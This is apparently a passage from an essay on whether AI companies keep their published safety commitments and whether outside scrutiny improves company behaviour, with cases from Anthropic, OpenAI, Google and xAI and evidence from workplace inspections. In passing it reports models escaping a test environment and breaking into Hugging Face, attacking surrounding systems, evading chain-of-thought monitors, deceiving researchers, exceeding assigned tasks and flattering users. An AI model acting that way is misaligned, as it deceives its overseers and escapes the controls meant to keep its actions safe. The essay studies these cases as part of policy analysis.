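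Google's case is harder to judge. It had committed to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model from the start.

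If Google ran the tests before the release, it kept its promise to evaluate the model and only described the evaluation badly. It broke that promise if it relied on the old tests. Competitive pressure could explain either company's haste, but neither gave it as a reason.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this commitment with the current, weaker one, which depends largely on what competitors do.

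Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the levels at which the old promise would be hardest to keep. One of its reasons was that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

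Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest standard for protecting model weights is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND had said that meeting this standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

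Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a more direct reason. He said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. He thought a company that stopped would probably lose its influence while others carried on, and no one would be safer. He denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky argued that the old promise made honest testing harder. He said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can reassure outsiders while making the test results they depend on less reliable.

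One critic, Gallagher, argued that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Another, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that AI companies which promise to do something safe and expensive later "renege as soon as the bill comes due". The only partial exception he could recall was when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board.

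Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new public risk reports but worried that, without the fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that raised an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

Anthropic said it changed its policy because of competition, weak political support and safeguards it could not build alone. The old policy did not prevent the change, but it did make it visible.

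### Is an open amendment a broken promise?

Strictly speaking, Anthropic weakened its promise rather than breaking it, because it changed the text before doing anything the old text ruled out. An open change also warns outsiders. If the company training Heron announces that it will no longer pause, outsiders can respond before the dangerous model exists, whereas if it promises to pause and secretly carries on, they have no reason to start watching more closely.

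GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz, who accused Anthropic of breaking its promises, still thanked it for saying so in advance.

Anthropic's defenders also point out that the policy had always allowed amendments. In an earlier version, Anthropic warned that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Mowshowitz answers that the new policy goes well beyond this, since it can let Anthropic be the first to reach a dangerous threshold.

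The stronger objection is about what people did because they believed the original promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When someone complained that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

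Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to make such laws more likely by showing that companies could follow them. But he conceded that the text of the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments look "much more ironclad" than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

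Ruben Bloom, another critic, described how these assurances had affected him. In 2022 people at Anthropic told him that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and offered this as a reason to worry less. When that assurance lapsed, the policy took its place. His account is direct testimony that company staff used such promises to calm outsiders, which the experiments on voluntary programmes could not show for AI. However, he belongs to a small circle of people who follow Anthropic closely, and he says he had predicted that competition would erode the promises, so his account does not show how many people became less vigilant.

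Thomas also said that staff could follow a discussion of something like the new approach as early as January 2025, and that many had seen similar drafts at least three months before publication. He rejected the idea that Anthropic made the decision at a single moment, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. Even so, outsiders relied for more than a year on a text that the company was considering replacing.

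Suppose a legislator abandoned a bill in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. She could reintroduce it after the 2026 announcement, but she would have lost two years, and the political mood may have changed. In the earlier formula, her share of the protection, *v*, fell because she expected the company's share, *a*, to rise later. Only *v* can now recover, and it may do so slowly.

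Habryka thought both sides were right. He thought Anthropic should have abandoned the old policy because it was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company responsible for having made the promise. That seems fair, because an amendment can be wise and still harm people who trusted the earlier version. Anthropic reduced that harm by explaining its reasons and adding regular risk reports. Several months' notice would have reduced it further by letting people restore their own checks before the promise lapsed.

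### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level was the most explicit such promise left among the largest American AI companies. In April 2025 the company said it had no Critical-level model and expected to update the framework before it had one. A commentary soon afterwards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to such a model.

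On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, added protection for the model's weights and began monitoring all tasks in which Astra acted as an agent. It also paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements.

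OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Its framework requires a halt only until the company has specified strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI set stricter requirements immediately. Someone who had read only the words "halt further development" would have expected a fuller stop.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models used. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, and the company restarted it on 28 August.

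On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In tests of attempts to bypass its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

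OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. This was an important weakness because monitoring was one of the safeguards behind OpenAI's decision. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

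### Did the framework or the break-in cause the delay?

Reporters gave different explanations for OpenAI's caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described the steps as following the framework's rules. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) linked the training pause to the model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

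Both explanations are partly right, because OpenAI took different steps for different reasons. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped some models from running code, and it later wrote that the two-week training pause had also followed the incident. Astra had not been involved. OpenAI would probably have taken these steps even without a framework.

The rules specific to Astra are better evidence that the framework mattered. Because OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to it. A company might have tightened security after a break-in anyway, but staff knew from the threshold which model to restrict and when to begin.

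Anthropic offers a rough comparison. It also found that its models had breached real systems during testing. But it said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Hacking ability alone can cross a threshold in OpenAI's policy but not in Anthropic's. This may help explain why the companies acted differently, but the incidents and the models also differed, so one comparison cannot show that it does.

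OpenAI had other reasons to be seen acting carefully. The Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before their release, and OpenAI voluntarily told it about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking also tells customers how capable the model is. But these motives do not easily explain why OpenAI used so much computing power on monitoring that customers would mostly never see.

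The episode also shows a weakness in the framework, which OpenAI had still not updated when Astra reached the Critical threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI had reorganised the staff responsible for the framework shortly before it had to apply the framework to Astra.

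### The model OpenAI did not release

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, attributes these details to the Wall Street Journal and adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

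Giving up a finished flagship model is a bigger sacrifice than holding one back for a few weeks, so this is strong evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can affect its decisions. It is weaker evidence that the published framework can, because the framework requires safeguards against misalignment in highly capable models but sets no limit on deception. Outsiders could point to a number that xAI had failed to meet, but they would have had no such number if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra.

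OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny, having disclosed six incidents of misbehaving models 12 days earlier, and California's attorney general was investigating it. Another incident involving a newly released model would have been very damaging. The commercial loss was also limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tests, the scrutiny and the recent launches probably all made the decision easier, but no public evidence shows how much each one mattered.

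### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help with making known kinds of weapon, and the higher one concerns new kinds. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

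The decision spared Anthropic any further obligations, so it does not show what the company would do if a model crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's point about pressure also applies here, since a company benefits from finding that its model falls below the threshold. The pressure should be weaker than under the old policy, because crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to pause by itself. An outside critic agreed with the decision, which is some reassurance, though he relied largely on evidence Anthropic had published.

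### What companies have been willing to give up

The table sorts the cases by what following each promise would have cost and what the company did.

| Promise | Cost of following it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power for alignment research, 2023 | Chips that other projects wanted | Not followed, according to Fortune |
| OpenAI's conditions for matching a careless rival, 2025 | None so far | Never tested |
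| Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, 2025 | New filters and tighter security | Kept at a cost, after an edit to the security standard |
| xAI's limit on lying, 2025 | Holding back a coding model | Not followed |
| Google's promise to evaluate major updates, 2026 | Possibly a short delay | Disputed |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Possibly a long halt | Amended before it would bind |
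| OpenAI's rules for a Critical model, 2026 | Weeks of delay and extra computing power | Kept at a cost, on OpenAI's reading of "halt" |
| OpenAI's alignment standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | One major release | Kept at a cost, though the standard was not public |
| Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, 2026 | None so far | Never tested |

Safety frameworks sometimes change what companies do. Anthropic built filters for Claude Opus 4 that its policy required, and OpenAI restricted Astra after the model approached a threshold the company had set years earlier. These cases are evidence against assuming that the company's improvement, *A*, is zero.

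OpenAI's slowdown also weakens one of Kaplan's arguments. Its competitors carried on, yet within a month OpenAI released what it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. A company can evidently pause briefly and stay competitive. But OpenAI resumed its work within weeks because it judged that it had found adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic was worried about safeguards that might take years to build or need a government's help. No company has yet had to decide whether to keep its policy when doing so would mean stopping for a year.

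## Does outside scrutiny make companies safer?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while California's attorney general was investigating it, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the investigation influenced that decision. The argument against publishing safety policies depends on whether outside checks make companies safer in general. If they don't, no safety is lost when outsiders relax their scrutiny after reading a safety framework. Some of the best measurements come from workplace safety, where government agencies have sometimes used lotteries to choose whom to inspect.

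### Inspections by lottery

Simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is misleading. Inspectors often visit dangerous workplaces where someone has just been hurt, which makes inspections look useless. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, which makes inspections look more useful than they are. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some firms in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which avoids both problems.

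Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. The inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and their injuries cost 26 per cent less. Both figures are imprecise, as the data are compatible with falls of 2 to 18 per cent in the number of injuries and 8 to 51 per cent in their cost. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

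The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the government. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous when it has become safer. Levine (2012), who presented the research to a congressional subcommittee, gave the extreme example of very large factories, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal agency OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. If regulators began to check how AI companies record incidents, the number of reported incidents would probably rise too, even if the models were behaving better.

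Reviewers at the Department of Labor rated the California evidence as moderate. Levine and colleagues did not have the list the agency drew its random sample from, so they had to choose comparison firms themselves. The inspected firms and the comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

The same three economists later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The table shows the result in several ways. The first two federal figures come from Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the work, and the last comes from Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*.

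| Lottery | What the figure measures | Fall in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| California | Effect of a random inspection on all injuries | 9.4 per cent |
| Federal | Effect of being chosen on serious injuries, over four years | 3 per cent |
| Federal | Effect on the 80 per cent of chosen workplaces that inspectors visited, over four years | 4 per cent |
| Federal | Effect of each inspection on serious injuries, over five years | 9 per cent |

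The 3 per cent figure narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It probably understates the effect of inspections, because within the next three years inspectors also visited about a quarter of the workplaces that had not been chosen. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented between 0.8 and 2.4 serious injuries, depending on the estimate, so each injury avoided cost roughly $1,400 to $4,250.

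These figures leave out any effect on firms that no inspector visited. Every firm that lost the lottery knew an inspector might still come, and some were probably more careful as a result. The lotteries therefore measure the effect of one more visit where inspectors already exist. Most AI developers are closer to having no inspections at all, and the lotteries can't show how companies behave under those conditions.

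The results suggest that the feedback in the earlier worked example, where a company left an eighth more danger once outsiders relaxed their scrutiny, was not unrealistically large. Firms that California passed over for inspection had about a tenth more injuries than those it inspected. But part of that difference comes from hazards that inspectors found and ordered firms to fix, and only the rest comes from firms becoming more careful on their own.

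### Surveillance and threats

Workplace inspectors enforce government rules, whereas AI companies write most of their own. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a closer parallel in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They examined American industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked which of those that had promised to police themselves did so.

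Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

Surveillance and threats both pressure a company, but a threat can lose its force as soon as the company promises to improve. Suppose the EPA tells a plant manager that it will prosecute unless she agrees to regular audits. She agrees, the EPA drops the matter, and she has little reason to do the audits well. A manager who expects an inspection next spring has a reason to do the audits every year. Short and Toffel also argued that an explicit threat can undermine a company's belief that it ought to obey the law. But regulators may be quicker to threaten plants they already distrust, so the threats may not explain the whole difference.

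Threats still help get companies to come forward. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Immunity from prosecution for what they reported also made plants more willing to report.

If AI companies behave like these plants, they are most likely to carry out their safety frameworks if people keep watching after publication, so outsiders would be relaxing when scrutiny matters most. If a company publishes a framework to stop a bill and legislators then drop the bill and turn to other issues, the company no longer faces the threat of that law or the legislators' scrutiny.

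### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said there was no card because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one when the model was ready for full launch. According to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken its promises to the White House and at an international summit.

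Google published a short card a week later. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. The document said that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and it mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, notes in the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google had also avoided Fortune's questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute was involved.

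Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter on 29 August, published by PauseAI, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". As Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that Apollo Research and two other firms had tested the model, and that the AI Security Institute had received the model only after the public release.

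Outside pressure changed what Google disclosed, but there is no public evidence that it changed the model, its safeguards or the way Google tested them. Google had promised a model card before Fortune's article appeared, so the reporting may only have sped up its release. Google's decision to name the testers is better evidence that scrutiny had an effect, because it had declined to do so for months. The disclosure showed that the government's own testers had no chance to find faults before release.

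### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. The company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

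The Decoder reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions both user feedback and the company's internal monitoring, so complaints may not have been the only cause. But OpenAI had released the update after its usual checks, and withdrew it because of what it learned in the next two days.

In those checks, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this feedback had probably worsened the flattery that other outsiders exposed.

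OpenAI also published a much longer explanation on 2 May. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had called its first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the new one (Willison, 2025). In it, OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when they were hard to measure. Every user could see that the old model had returned, but outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had changed its release process.

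Users were well placed to catch this fault. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and excessive praise is easy to recognise. Few users would notice that a model had become better at helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Ofcom and Grok

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in bikinis. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It had received a reply from xAI on 9 January and was pressing the company to explain how it was protecting British users.

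X changed the product in stages. By 9 January it had restricted image generation to paying subscribers, though NPR (2026) found that other users could still make a few such pictures before X asked them to pay $8 a month. NPR also found from Grok's public images that it had stopped producing images of scantily dressed women several days into the year, but still sometimes produced similar images of men. On 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, xAI limited image editing for all users. Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk’s climbdown* (2026) quotes Ofcom calling this "a welcome development" and saying its investigation would continue.

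The new limits were narrower than the announcement implied, so anyone who had read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the limits reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the separate Grok Assistant on X. On the morning after the announcement, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear.

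Ofcom was only partly responsible for the change. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a backlash in many countries, and X had begun to restrict the feature before the formal investigation. The case is still good evidence that outside pressure can change an AI product quickly, at least when the harm is visible and plainly illegal.

Making such a change last is harder. X said it would block some images only in places where they are illegal, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that October, Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, explained that the regulator can start seeking a court order to disrupt a service's business only while the service is breaking its duties. A site can avoid the order by blocking British users,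 then become available again later. He was writing about online services in general, but the same weakness could apply to a feature that a company switches off during an investigation.

Ofcom was also monitoring how X handled reports of hate and terrorist content. X submitted its first quarterly report in October, and its responses had become faster. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed the content. Speed is easy to measure and report, so a company under scrutiny may improve it before it improves its decisions about content.

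### Reasons to expect less from scrutiny

California's inspectors could enter a workplace and had written rules to check it against. Most people who watch AI companies have neither advantage. The 60 parliamentarians could see that a document was missing, but they could not have judged whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. The AI Security Institute might have been able to, but it did not have the model in time. Embedded assessors see far more, though they cannot stop a release. Even poorly informed critics may do some good, because a company can behave better when it fears embarrassment.

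Scrutiny can also lead companies to hide problems. OSHA has often used reported injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect, which gives firms a reason to underreport injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that this method sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses dangerous firms whose records are inaccurate.

AI companies can also decide that a disclosure rule doesn't apply. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many tests. OpenAI may have been right, but such labels become more attractive if critics punish companies for whatever they disclose. The EPA's experience with immunity suggests that regulators can get more candour from companies if they accept weaker punishment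 for self-reported faults.

Scrutiny of one company can also draw attention away from another that deserves it more. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July, and OpenAI had published its report on a research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first card. British legislators therefore had little reason to think Google was the most careless company they could have chosen. Less than five months after the letter, regulators were dealing with Grok's images, though a report on Grok 4 might not have mentioned image editing.

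Choosing targets well can matter as much as the number of checks. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors where visits would do the most good. People who watch AI companies could make a similar gain only if they can tell careful companies from careless ones.

Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs are exempt from routine inspections. Levine warned at a hearing about them that members' low injury rates did not show that the programmes worked, because a firm needs a low rate to join. If 100 firms with average records adopted a useless safety system, some would have fewer injuries two years later purely by chance. Only those firms could join, and they would then be exempt from routine inspections because they had been lucky.
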